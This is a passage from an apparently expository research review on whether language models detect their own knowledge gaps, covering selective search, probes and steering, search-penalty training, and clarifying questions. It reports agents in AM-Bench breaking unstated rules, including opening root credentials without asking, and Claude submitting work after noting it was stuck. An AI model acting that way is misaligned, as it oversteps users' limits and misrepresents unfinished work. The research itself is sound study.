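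On average, Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers were slightly less factual with its searches than without them. It may have searched on many messages it could already answer, though this could still be reasonable where a search uses very few resources.

Wu and colleagues found less favourable results for GPT-5.5. They asked it and six open models to describe 500 people, places and other things named in real chat logs. GPT-5.5 searched for 32% of them, close to the 39% for which searching improved its score, but it often searched for the wrong ones. Its average factuality score was 0.85 when it decided for itself whether to search, the same as when it couldn't search and slightly below the 0.86 it achieved when it had to search every time.

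GPT-5.5 would have scored 0.94 if it had searched only when searching helped. That target is somewhat unfair because it takes the better of two answers, one with search and one without, after seeing both. GPT-5.5's answers vary from run to run, so one of the two will often be better by chance, which no model could predict. Even so, GPT-5.5's own choices about when to search produced no measurable gain over never searching.

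Some of the open models in the same experiment weren't selective at all. Mistral Small 3.1 never searched and Llama 3.2 3B always did, so both had a selectivity of zero, like subjects C and B in the first table of the tube task.

### How often do models guess when they can't search?

Developers and testing companies more often report what a model does without any tools. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. A wrong answer lowers a model's score, but declining to answer doesn't. The testing company Artificial Analysis, where they work, also publishes what it calls a hallucination rate:

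**wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + declined questions)**

This is the share of questions a model answers wrongly, out of all those it doesn't get fully right. It is roughly how often the model guesses when it lacks the answer.

The rates differ widely among current models. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* puts the lowest at 4%, for two versions of Google's Gemini 4. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%, and a net score (the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones) of 67. It was therefore wrong on about 12% of all questions, which means it guessed on a little over half of the 21% it didn't get right.

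Newer models don't always guess less. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the newly released GPT-6 Astra attempted an answer on 51% of the questions it didn't get right, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the rate rose from 63.6% for Claude Fable 5 to 72.6% for Claude Fable 5.1. These figures aren't directly comparable with the current ones, because the company has since removed questions that had become too easy.

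A low guessing rate does not necessarily show that a model knows what it knows, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%. The third-lowest rate, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a far smaller model than the leading ones. As with an ape's rate of looking on unseen trials, the figure means little unless we also know how often the model declines questions it could have answered.

Some models evidently do this. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, a report on the model's tests and risks, compares it with Mythos 5 on factual questions without tools. Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often and gave more right answers and more wrong ones, with a slightly lower net score. This looks more like a greater willingness to answer than a better sense of which answers were right.

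How often a model guesses without a search tool is also a poor guide to how often it will search when it has one. In Pathirage and Srijomkwan's test, GPT-5 mini declined to answer only 50% of the news questions without a search tool, but searched on 91.5% of them with one. Mistral Small declined a similar share, 43%, but searched on only 20%.

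## Do models register their knowledge gaps internally, and can training make searches follow them?

Researchers can often tell from a language model's internal activations whether it will fail a task without a tool, but it is much less clear that the model uses this information to decide whether to search. Training can remove many needless searches, although we don't yet know what the trained models are responding to.

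### Reading the need for a tool before the answer

As a model processes a prompt, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a piece of information from these activations. In May 2026, *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* introduced the When2Tool benchmark and used probes to test whether activations show when a model needs a tool.

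The benchmark covers three kinds of need. Some tasks are too hard to compute, such as multiplying numbers in the trillions. Others ask for facts the model may not have stored. The rest require following a procedure through many steps, such as tracing a long program. Each kind has easy, medium and hard versions. For example, the factual questions range from when humans first landed on the Moon (easy) to when the Accord of Velmorath was signed (hard). No model can have learned the accord's date, because the researchers made the accord up. Without tools, six models solved on average 69% of the easy tasks, 54% of the medium ones and 16% of the hard ones.

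The researchers trained a separate probe for each model:

1. They ran the model on 900 training tasks without tools and labelled the ones it failed as needing a tool.
2. They gave the model each task again and recorded the activations in every layer at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything.
3. They fitted a formula that turns those activations into a probability:

**p(tool needed) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))**

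Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. Fitting the formula means choosing w and b so that the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible.

On 2,250 new tasks, the probes had AUROC scores between 0.89 and 0.96. AUROC is the chance that a probe gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen task that needs a tool than to one that doesn't. Guessing would score 0.5.

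The researchers wrote two opening sentences for the model's response and used the probe to choose between them. If the probe's probability was below a threshold, the response began "I can solve this directly without using a tool." Otherwise, it began "I need to use a tool for this question." The model then wrote the rest of the response and could still do the opposite. The table shows the results with a threshold of 0.5.

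| Model | Probe's AUROC | Accuracy, normal prompt | Tool calls, normal prompt | Accuracy, with probe | Tool calls, with probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.89 | 88.2% | 2,709 | 88.3% | 2,128 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.95 | 89.2% | 2,118 | 88.5% | 1,309 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.96 | 93.7% | 2,211 | 92.4% | 1,227 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.95 | 94.1% | 2,404 | 90.1% | 1,155 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.93 | 79.5% | 3,708 | 69.7% | 2,381 |
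| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.94 | 83.1% | 4,377 | 88.3% | 2,871 |

On average, the models made 38% fewer calls and lost 1.7 percentage points of accuracy. But accuracy fell by nearly 10 points for the smaller Llama model and rose by 5 for the larger one.

Telling a model to use tools sparingly worked less well. Qwen3-14B made 1,020 calls, but its accuracy fell to 77.3% because it also skipped calls it needed. When it had to reason about whether it needed a tool before acting, it reached 92.0% accuracy with 1,589 calls. The probe, with a lower threshold, reached 94.1% with only 1,509 calls. The Llama models did far worse when they had to reason first. They wrote that they would call a tool but almost never produced a valid call, and the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B fell to 31.2%. This seems to be a problem with formatting calls, so it is little evidence of whether the models could judge when they needed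 a tool.

The probe also did better than the model's own judgement. The researchers asked Qwen3-4B whether it could solve each task without tools and used its answer in place of the probe's probability. At about 0.76 tool calls per task, accuracy was 87.1% with the model's answer and 90.4% with the probe. The comparison favours the probe, which was trained on 900 labelled tasks, while the model had not been trained to judge its own ability. In an extreme case, Llama-3.1-8B answered "no" for all 817 TruthfulQA questions when Cheng and colleagues asked whether it needed to search.

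### How much of the saving comes from the probe?

Part of such savings may have nothing to do with a knowledge gap. Cheng and colleagues trained similar probes and used them to force or forbid each call. For Qwen3-8B on arithmetic, the share of wrong decisions (a needless call or a missed one) fell from 41.6% to 9.4%. But this model could reliably solve about 86% of the problems without a calculator and called it on nearly half of them anyway. Forbidding every call would have reduced its wrong decisions to about 14%. Most of the improvement therefore came from calling less, and only the last few points required telling problems apart. Telling them apart mattered more for Llama-3.1-8B. The probe cut its wrong decisions from 37.8% to 14.8%, whereas forbidding all calls would have raised them to about 41%.

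The tests of Qwen3-4B on ordinary question-answering datasets have the same problem. On 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions combine facts from several articles, the model made 670 searches for 250 questions with the normal prompt and got 36.4% right. With a probe trained on other questions from that dataset, it made 297 searches, 56% fewer, and got 39.2% right. But a prompt that said tool use was *mandatory* also reduced searches to 312, with 36.0% accuracy. The model had evidently been searching several times per question for reasons unrelated to any lack of knowledge, since a change of wording was enough to stop it.

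### A gap in knowledge or a hard question?

A probe could predict failure from how hard a task looks, without detecting anything about the model's knowledge. For example, any reader could guess that a small model will get trillion-scale sums wrong. The When2Tool researchers checked this by training a second probe only to tell easy tasks from hard ones. With a similar number of tool calls, Qwen3-4B was right 82.2% of the time using that probe and 84.8% using the original. The researchers acknowledge that this doesn't show the original probe is independent of visible difficulty. The second probe also had fewer training examples.

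The probes also worked within each difficulty level, with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.91 on medium tasks. But the medium tasks span 15 types, from date arithmetic to secret codes, so a probe could do well by learning which types a model usually fails, without detecting anything about the particular task.

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, describe this problem for factual questions. If a model is good at science and bad at history, a probe can predict its errors from the topic. If some questions offer two possible answers and others are open, the probe can learn that the model gets more of the first kind right, even by guessing. They therefore estimate a model's awareness of its own knowledge by subtraction:

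**prediction from the model's own state ≈ prediction from everything − prediction from the question alone**

They conclude that existing methods for predicting errors rely heavily on the question.

A more direct test compares two models on the same questions. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B each learned to predict which questions it would get right and which the other would. The two were about equally good at predicting any given model's results, so neither had an advantage in predicting its own.

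Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, suspected that an advantage might exist but be hard to see. Models of similar size mostly get the same questions right and the same ones wrong, and in these experiments their results matched on about 80% of factual questions. A probe that reads Llama's activations can therefore predict Qwen's errors quite well just by predicting Llama's. So the researchers trained probes on all the questions, then tested them only on those that one model got right and the other got wrong.

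On factual questions, probes that read a model's own activations did about 5% better than probes that read another model's. The advantage held for all three models and all three factual datasets, but there was none in mathematics. This difference makes sense, since the same math problems will be hard for two models of similar ability, while which obscure facts each has stored depends more on the details of its training. The advantage on facts also grew from early to later layers, as we would expect if it came from retrieving a memory.

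This is the best evidence that a model's activations carry information about gaps in its own knowledge. It also suggests that this information is a small part of what probes usually detect, so an AUROC of 0.95 on a mixture of sums, ciphers and invented treaties should not be read as a measure of self-knowledge.

### Changing the signal and counting the calls

A model may not use a signal about its own knowledge gaps when it makes decisions, even if researchers can detect that signal. To test this, researchers change the signal and see whether the model's behaviour changes. They usually do this by steering, which means adding a fixed list of numbers (a direction) to the model's activations as it runs.

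Steering can change whether a model calls a tool. Cheng and colleagues trained one probe to predict whether a model needed a tool and another to predict whether it would call one. Steering along the second probe's direction corrected between 66% and 100% of wrong decisions, depending on the model and the task. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) read the decision from the activations of two reasoning models before the models had written any reasoning. Steering reversed up to 79% of decisions, while a direction taken from an unrelated task reversed none. The written reasoning often justified the new decision. When asked to play a song with only a volume control available, Qwen3-4B normally wrote that it couldn't. After steering, it gave reasons why setting the volume to 100 was the right action.

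The researchers found these directions by comparing cases in which the model called a tool with cases in which it didn't, so the directions represent the coming action. Steering the model with them is like stimulating the part of an ape's brain that makes it bend down in the tube task. The ape would look more often, but we wouldn't learn whether ignorance normally makes it look.

In *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering*, Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026) steered five models to call tools more or less often. On questions that needed up-to-date information, Llama-3.1-8B normally made 2.05 calls per question and was right 56% of the time. Suppressing calls reduced these figures to 1.50 calls and 45% accuracy, while encouraging calls raised the number to 3.87 but lowered accuracy to 44%. Neither intervention made the model search more appropriately. They also found that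 searching, running code and questioning the user had largely distinct activation directions. All three might still depend on a common signal of ignorance that is separate from these directions.

The most important experiment would steer the direction for *needing* a tool and count the model's tool calls. Cheng and colleagues had such a direction but did not steer it, arguing that doing so would not be meaningful because nothing in a model's output directly shows whether it registers a need. But counting calls can test whether the need signal drives searching. If strengthening the signal led to more searches and weakening it led to fewer, the model would be using the signal or something closely tied to it.

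They rely instead on geometry. In the last layers, just before the model chooses its next token, the directions for needing a tool and calling one were almost at right angles. They infer that models often know they need a tool but fail to act on it. This is possible, but in a space with thousands of dimensions almost any two unrelated directions are nearly at right angles, and the need signal could have influenced the decision in an earlier layer. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) also warns that the angle between a probe's direction and an intervention's may not show how related the two are.

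In that study, a probe could read a signal that predicted whether answers would be correct, but steering in seven different directions did not consistently make them correct. This is perhaps not surprising, since changing a signal about whether the model knows an answer doesn't give it the answer. A signal that the model lacks an answer should affect whether it searches or declines to answer, and the study measured neither.

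Steering can also mislead in the opposite way. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a direction that separates correct answers from answers that used to be correct. Adding it changed what the models answered, but removing it had no effect, so they did not normally depend on it. Showing that a model uses a signal therefore requires testing the effect of removing it as well as adding it. The same study found that systems that search when the model's confidence is low missed most of the outdated facts. A model can be confident of an outdated answer, just as it can be of a learned misconception.

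The closest causal evidence is about declining to answer. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, measured models' confidence on 1,000 factual questions with four possible answers, then added a fifth option, to decline. Confidence predicted declining far better than the question's difficulty or topic did. Steering the internal confidence of one model, Gemma 3 27B, could move the share of questions it declined from 66.5% to 7.0%.

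To find the direction for confidence, they compared 25 confident trials with 25 unconfident ones. The model had answered correctly on all 50, so the direction could not just separate right answers from wrong ones. But they defined confidence as the probability of the best answer minus the probability of declining, which was the fifth option. The direction may therefore partly encode a tendency to decline, which would be the same problem as with the tool-call directions. It is similarly hard to tell whether an ape is uncertain or just not strongly drawn to a tube. A direction taken from the first round of questions, when the model could not decline, would be more convincing.

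*U-Space* (2026) likewise reports that adding a direction for ambiguity made a model less confident in its reasoning, but we can't tell from this whether the model would have searched. Together, these experiments make it plausible that a sense of uncertainty influences what models do, but none of them changed a signal of a knowledge gap and then measured whether the model searched.

### Why rewarding right answers teaches needless search

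Developers often use reinforcement learning to teach models to search. The model attempts each question several times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the model more likely to write attempts like those that scored above average. In the simplest version, the score depends only on the final answer. For example, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025), a method called Search-R1 scores an attempt by whether its answer matches the correct one.

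This score doesn't penalise searching. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time from memory and 97% of the time after searching. Searching earns 0.97 on average and answering directly earns 0.95, so training favours searching, even though 95 searches in 100 were unnecessary. If 0.05 were deducted for each search, searching would earn 0.92 and the model would do better to answer directly. In the rule for when a look is worthwhile, this training sets the penalty for looking to zero, so the best policy is to look almost every time.

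Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAAS*, trained a model by rewarding only correct answers. By step 50 of training, it almost never answered without searching. The share of its searches made after it had already found enough evidence also kept rising, and eventually approached half.

The obvious remedy is to subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for each search. When Tang and colleagues tried this, accuracy was lower than without the penalty, and training collapsed at around step 250 as the model stopped making searches it needed. This could happen if, early in training, a model answers 10% of hard questions correctly from memory and only 14% with a search, because it is still poor at using the results. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1, searching adds 0.04 to the expected reward, which is less than a penalty of 0.05. The model would then learn not to search, and would never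 get the practice that would have made searching worthwhile.

A fixed rule about which questions to search for doesn't work well either, because the model's abilities change during training. The share of questions it could answer without searching rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300.

### How SAAS follows a moving boundary

SAAS is a training method that keeps measuring what the model can answer and sets the penalty accordingly. For each question, the model makes one group of attempts with search disabled and another with search available. The results put the question into one of three classes:

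| Class | Attempts without search | Attempts with search | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search needed | At least two correct | Any result | For every search |
| Search needed | None correct | At least one correct | Only for searches beyond the fewest that led to a correct answer |
| Undetermined | Any other combination | | None |

An attempt that makes N searches receives a penalty of αN in the first class and α × max(0, N − N_min) in the second, where α sets the size of the penalty and N_min is the smallest number of searches in any correct attempt. If α is 0.1, a correct answer to a question that the model can answer from memory scores 1.0 without searching and 0.8 after two searches. In the second class, when N_min is 2, a correct answer scores 1.0 after two searches and 0.8 after four.

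The penalty applies only to fully correct answers. A model therefore can't gain by giving a quick wrong answer in order to avoid it.

Training has two stages. The first rewards only answer quality, so the model learns to use the search tool before any penalties apply. The penalties begin when its results stop improving. In the training run that Tang and colleagues show, the average number of searches per question then fell from about 2.0 to below 1.0, while answer quality dipped slightly and recovered.

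They tested the method on seven question-answering datasets. The table gives averages for Qwen2.5-7B. The needless-search rate is how often the model searched when it could have answered from stored knowledge.

| Training | Accuracy | Searches per question | Needless-search rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, no search tool | 29.1% | 0 | |
| Copying its own successful attempts | 45.7% | 1.56 | 52.5% |
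| Search-R1 | 42.9% | 1.25 | 82.8% |
| HiPRAG | 49.8% | 2.19 | 100.0% |
| SAAS | 48.7% | 0.97 | 45.9% |

HiPRAG, which scores each search by how informative its results are, was slightly more accurate but searched on every question the model could have answered without searching. With the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, SAAS had the highest accuracy and the fewest searches. Its accuracy was 45.8% with 1.13 searches per question, compared with 43.6% and 1.89 for HiPRAG.

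The smaller model's accuracy depended on both the staging and the repeated measurement. It fell to 40.9% when Tang and colleagues applied the penalties from the start, and to 42.8% when they sorted the questions into classes only once, before training.

Even so, SAAS left the larger model searching on almost half of the questions it could have answered without searching. A much simpler method, copying successful attempts, came within seven points of that rate. Tang and colleagues also don't report how often the trained model searched on questions it *couldn't* answer, so we don't know how selective its searching was.

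The survey describes IKEA, which gives correct answers a larger bonus when they took fewer searches. A wrong answer earns nothing if the model didn't search and a separate amount if it did. When that amount is positive, a model that is likely to be wrong does better to search than to guess. IKEA doesn't need paired attempts, but it rewards using fewer searches on every question, including those that require several. Unlike SAAS, which mainly teaches a model when not to start searching, *BAPO* (2026) describes a method that teaches it when to stop relying on search. The method rewards the answer "I don't know" when none of the model's attempts at a question succeed. It suspends this reward when the model starts to overuse the phrase, so that the model doesn't learn to give up too easily.

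Showing a model examples of good decisions was less effective. When2Tool trained Qwen3-4B on 6,000 tasks, with direct answers where the model had succeeded without tools and tool calls where it had failed. After training, the model made 1.00 tool calls per task, up from 0.94.

### What has a trained model learned?

SAAS classifies questions by what the model itself can answer, which is a better standard than the date of a news story. But the model isn't given these classes during training. It only receives higher rewards for some attempts than for others, and it can use any feature of a question that predicts the reward. If it usually knows the capitals of large countries but not the directors of minor films, it can learn to search whenever a question is about films. Such a rule would reduce needless searches without any internal signal of what the model knows. The wild macaques raise a similar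 doubt, because they had practised choosing from memory before anyone tested whether they would look before choosing.

The results for separate datasets suggest that whether SAAS searches depends partly on the type of question. It searched needlessly on 29.4% of the answerable questions in TriviaQA, a collection of trivia, but on 78.0% of those in MuSiQue, whose questions combine several facts and usually do require a search. If its searches depended only on whether it had the answer, the two rates should be similar. A rule such as "search if the question has several parts" would produce the difference, but so would uncertain memory, since the model is probably less sure of its answers to complicated questions even when they are correct.

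Tang and colleagues trained the model on two of the seven datasets, and the benefit carried over to the others. The model therefore didn't just learn a rule that works only for the training questions. It may still have learned one that works only for similar questions, because all seven datasets consist of factual questions in similar styles. The When2Tool probe transferred less well. Without retraining, its AUROC on six ordinary datasets was between 0.67 and 0.80, well below its scores on its own benchmark. It did better on a test that included task types left out of its training, but it had been trained on three of the five types in each category, so most of the test was familiar.

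A more decisive experiment would change what the model knows without changing the questions. After training a model to search selectively, researchers could teach it the answers to half of the questions it normally searches for. A model that relied on the type of question would keep searching for all of them, while one that used an internal signal should stop searching for the answers it had just learned. The researchers would also need to teach it other facts about the people and places in the remaining questions. Otherwise, it might stop searching in the first half merely because the names had become familiar.

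They could also train two models on each other's classes, penalizing each for searching when the *other* could have answered. If both became as selective about their own gaps as models trained in the normal way, they must have learned what makes questions hard in general. This comparison should use questions that only one of the two can answer, as in the work of Ashuach and colleagues. If training does teach a model to use an internal signal, steering that signal should change the number of searches more after training than before, while the question's wording stays the same.

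## Do models ask when a request leaves out something they need?

Some models ask much more often when a request is incomplete, but others hardly ever ask, or ask just as often when nothing is missing. Instructions can change which of these patterns a model follows, so a single rate of asking is hard to interpret.

### A gap that only the user can fill

A model can search the web for a fact it has not stored, but a search can't show what a user has in mind. *LHAW* (2026), which describes a way of removing details from long tasks, gives the example of a request to send a report to "the team" without making clear which team. The agent has to ask someone who knows which team is meant, much as the infants could ask a parent for help.

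Coding tasks often have gaps of this kind. In an example from Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, an agent has to write a database query that counts "quick pit stops", but nobody has defined "quick". A complete version of the request might specify stops shorter than 25 seconds. Given that version, a selective asker writes the query without asking anything. Given the incomplete version, it should:

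1. check whether the database or its documentation defines "quick";
2. if not, ask how short a stop has to be;
3. use the answer in the query.

A model can fail in three ways. It may not notice that "quick" needs a definition, assume a cutoff of 30 seconds, and return a plausible but wrong count. It may notice, but ask only whether the user has any further requirements. Or it may get the right cutoff and still write the wrong query.

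Such pairs of requests resemble the tube task more than most tests of web search do. The researcher creates the gap by deleting a few words, much as Call and Carpenter put up a screen. The researcher usually doesn't need to find out what the model has stored, because its training can't have included what a particular user means by "quick".

### The same coding task with and without the details

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) made 500 such pairs from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real problems reported in Python software. A language model rewrote each report as a short summary, mostly by removing code and error messages. Six models received either the full report or the summary, and could question another model that played the user and had the full report.

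The instructions encouraged questions to different degrees. The neutral version said that the model could ask if anything was unclear, and the strongest said that asking was critical to success. The published error rates give the following results:

| Model | Asked, incomplete (neutral) | Asked, complete (neutral) | Selectivity (neutral) | Asked, incomplete (strong) | Asked, complete (strong) | Selectivity (strong) |
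|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 8% | 48 points | 82% | 3% | 79 points |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19% | 0% | 19 points | 90% | 36% | 54 points |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3% | 0% | 3 points | 34% | 6% | 28 points |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 69% | 30% | 39 points | 6% | 4% | 2 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% | 46% | −3 points | 94% | 93% | 1 point |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 0% | 0 points | 0% | 0% | 0 points |

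Encouragement made Llama ask about twice as often but no more selectively, so its questions look like a habit that the instructions strengthened. Claude Sonnet 4 became more selective, asking more about the summaries and less about the full reports. Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored highest, at 67 points, with intermediate encouragement, and asked too much with stronger encouragement. DeepSeek-v2 asked less when encouraged more, which is hard to explain.

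Qwen 3 Coder never asked, but when Vijayvargiya and colleagues required questions in another experiment, it asked about six per task, more than Claude Sonnet 4 or Llama. Never asking therefore doesn't show that a model is unable to ask. Similarly, the macaque Paku did not look until researchers made looking very easy.

Some of the questions Qwen didn't ask may also have been unnecessary, because a model doesn't need to ask for details it already knows. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that Qwen filled in missing details from its own knowledge, sometimes correctly. Similarly, Trinh and colleagues avoided SWE-bench Verified because leading models have memorised many of its problems.

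The summaries are also shorter than the full reports and contain less code, so a model could score well by asking whenever a report is short, just as an ape could look whenever there has been a screen. Even Claude Sonnet 4's 79 points don't rule this out. A better control would remove an equally long passage that the model doesn't need. The researchers also counted only questions asked in the first three turns, which penalises a model that explores the code thoroughly before asking.

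### Knowing that something is missing and knowing what

To ask a useful question, a model has to identify what is missing. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) tests this with reasoning problems that each lack exactly one fact. In a simple case, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the task is to work out how many she has now. The model is given a list of questions and has to choose the one about how many eggs Janet had to begin with.

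OpenAI's o1-preview chose the right question to ask on 91% of school mathematics problems, but on only 50% of logic problems and 42% of planning problems, which involved rearranging stacks of blocks. The logic and planning scores could be low just because those problems are hard. Li and colleagues therefore restored the missing fact and looked only at problems that a model could then solve. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking chose the right question on 54% of the planning problems it could solve this way, compared with 47% of all planning problems. It often couldn't identify the missing fact even when it could solve the problem with that fact included.

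Restricting the logic problems in this way removed almost none of them, so their nearly unchanged scores are not evidence of an even clearer separation. A problem stayed in if the model solved any one of its completed versions, which a model can often do by guessing because the answer is yes or no. For Gemma 2 2B, a very small model, 1,101 of 1,150 problems stayed in, although it almost never chose the right question.

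In another test, the models saw a mixture of complete and incomplete problems and could answer "not sure". About 42% of the planning problems were incomplete, but GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking said they were not sure on only 0.7% to 4.6%. The ability to tell whether something was missing correlated only weakly with the ability to identify what it was (0.09 to 0.29). Jordan and colleagues proposed a similar separation between the two abilities in capuchins, which peeked more when the cups were opaque but did not reliably look in the right place.

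These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may well do better. The planning result is also weak evidence about requests like the one for quick pit stops, because a model may need a long calculation to discover that a planning problem has no definite answer, while an undefined word is visible in the request.

### Gaps that appear during the work

Some gaps become apparent only after the agent has started work. HiL-Bench has 300 tasks, half in software and half in databases, each with three to five details that are missing, ambiguous or contradictory. The agent can ask a simulated colleague questions, and the colleague supplies a detail only if the question is about it. The table shows the database results, counting a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeded.

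| Model | Solved with all details | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that matched a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |

GPT-5.4 missed most of the gaps, while Gemini found more of them but wasted more questions. The drop in solved tasks is so large partly because an agent has to fill *every* gap. If a model has an independent 60% chance of finding each of four gaps, it will find all four in about 13% of attempts (0.6⁴ ≈ 0.13).

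Claude Opus 4.6 found only 11% of the gaps when it had the task description but no access to the database, and 61% when it could explore the database. Asking every question at the start therefore wouldn't work here, and an agent that works for a while before asking may be right to do so.

Models that noticed a gap didn't always ask about it. In 45% of one class of Claude's failures, Claude wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway. Trinh and colleagues conclude that detecting uncertainty and resolving it are separate skills. That seems reasonable, although a language model classified the failures, and a model's written reasoning is an imperfect guide to what determines its actions.

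HiL-Bench can't measure selectivity in the sense used for the tube task, because models could ask questions only in tasks where something was missing. Its measure of wasted questions can also count sensible ones against a model, because the simulated colleague treats any question as irrelevant unless it concerns a gap that the researchers planted.

### Getting an answer and using it

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates the quality of a model's questions from what it does with the replies. Its 100 tasks come from real software jobs on the freelance site Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. A model first questions a simulated client, then builds the software without further help. In a separate run that continues from the same conversation, it answers questions about what the client wants.

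GPT-5.6 Luna completed 6% of the tasks when it couldn't question the client, 49% when it could, and 75% when it received all the requirements at the start. The 26-point gap between the last two results arose because it learned less from asking questions and interpreting the replies than from a full description. GPT-6 Astra did best of nine models when it had to ask, completing 67%.

When the client had fully explained a requirement missing from the original request, the models misunderstood it fairly rarely, later giving a wrong answer about it 2.8% to 6.4% of the time. A correct answer did not guarantee correct software. Similarly, when the chimpanzee Rita looked into a tube and found it empty, she usually still chose it.

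In Ambig-SWE, Qwen 3 Coder sometimes asked the user which files it needed to change, received the answer, and then searched the code for the same files anyway. In those cases, the question seems to have been part of a fixed procedure rather than an attempt to find something out.

SWE-Clar uses only incomplete requests and tells the models to ask, so it shows how useful their questions are but not whether they would refrain from asking when a request is complete. The experiment in which dogs chose an informative person had the same limitation.

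### Which gaps prompt a question?

Models ask far less often about a missing rule than about a missing goal. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used one complete and six incomplete versions of each of 48 computer tasks. The tasks were run with five models and four harnesses, the programs that give a model its instructions and files and carry out its tool calls. The table shows how often the agents asked in 2,880 runs of each version.

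| What the request left unclear | Ambiguous | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| The goal, such as what to produce | 13.2% | 31.8% |
| The context, such as which data to use | 11.7% | 15.6% |
| The constraints, such as which files are off limits | 5.8% | 4.9% |

When the constraints were missing, the agents finished the task in 77.5% of runs, about as often as with complete instructions. But every finished run broke a rule that the researchers had removed from the request. The test is partly unfair because agents can't be expected to ask about a rule they have no reason to suspect. In some cases, though, they did have a reason. For example, agents opened a packet of root credentials, which a careful person would ask about first.

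The pattern resembles response competition, the idea that an animal looks only when it has no competing urge to reach. An agent given no goal has no obvious next step, so it may ask. An ambiguous goal leaves it several possible next steps, and a missing rule doesn't stop it from continuing. A model could therefore ask mainly when it has no obvious next step, whether or not it detects what is missing. Even then it may not ask. In 141 runs with missing goals, GLM-5.3 in the Codex harness left the task unfinished without breaking a rule 112 times, and it asked a question in only 55 of those.

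How often agents ask also depends on the harness. Agents asked in 26.6% of incomplete runs with one harness, NullClaw, and in 8.5% to 10.7% with the others. DeepSeek-v4-pro asked in 47.3% of such runs with NullClaw and 3.0% with another harness, OpenClaw. But GPT-5.6 Sol asked less often with NullClaw (10.5%) than with OpenClaw (19.4%).

Models asked more often with NullClaw than with the other three harnesses on average. The increase was 17.0 percentage points on incomplete requests and 6.3 on complete ones, so selectivity was about 11 points higher. The same model may therefore seem more or less sensitive to missing information depending on the harness it runs in.

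### What can usage logs show?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed 500,000 everyday sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

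The doubt is larger than that concession suggests, because the logs don't record what information Claude lacked. Complex tasks usually take more steps, so an agent that stopped to ask at random steps would also ask more often on complex tasks. Product features such as Plan Mode can also encourage stops, and Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask about ambiguous tasks.

The reasons for stopping are more informative. Claude itself sorted a sample of stops by cause:

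| Why Claude Code stopped | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing passwords or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Only the 13% clearly involve the kind of gap that experiments create by deleting part of a request. An agent may offer a choice between approaches because the decision depends on a preference that only the user knows, or it may do so as a courtesy. It can also ask for approval when it already has all the information it needs.

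Agents may also ask questions to bring their work to an end. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026), an analysis of people using coding agents to speed up software, counted 35 multiple-choice questions from Claude Code, 24 of which included an option to accept the current state or stop. Such a question lets the user choose, but it does not necessarily mean that the agent lacks information it needs.

Logs could provide better evidence if researchers replayed some sessions with the user's answer to the agent's question added to the original request. If the agent no longer asked that question but still asked others, the missing detail probably prompted the question. If it asked anyway, the cause was more likely habit or the product's instructions.

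### Does training make questions more selective?

Ordinary training can teach a model not to ask. Suppose a coding task leaves out a detail that the model can guess correctly 30% of the time. If the model gets a reward of 1 for correct finished work and 0 otherwise, and nobody answers its questions, guessing gets an average reward of 0.3 and asking gets 0. A model trained this way would learn to guess however uncertain it was, so its failure to ask would be weak evidence that it hadn't noticed the missing detail.

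Telling a model to ask is not a reliable remedy. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that prompting made models either question every request or ask too vaguely to recover the missing information. They therefore use reinforcement learning with two rewards. One depends on whether the request really was ambiguous, which teaches the model when to ask. The other measures how much the user's reply helps:

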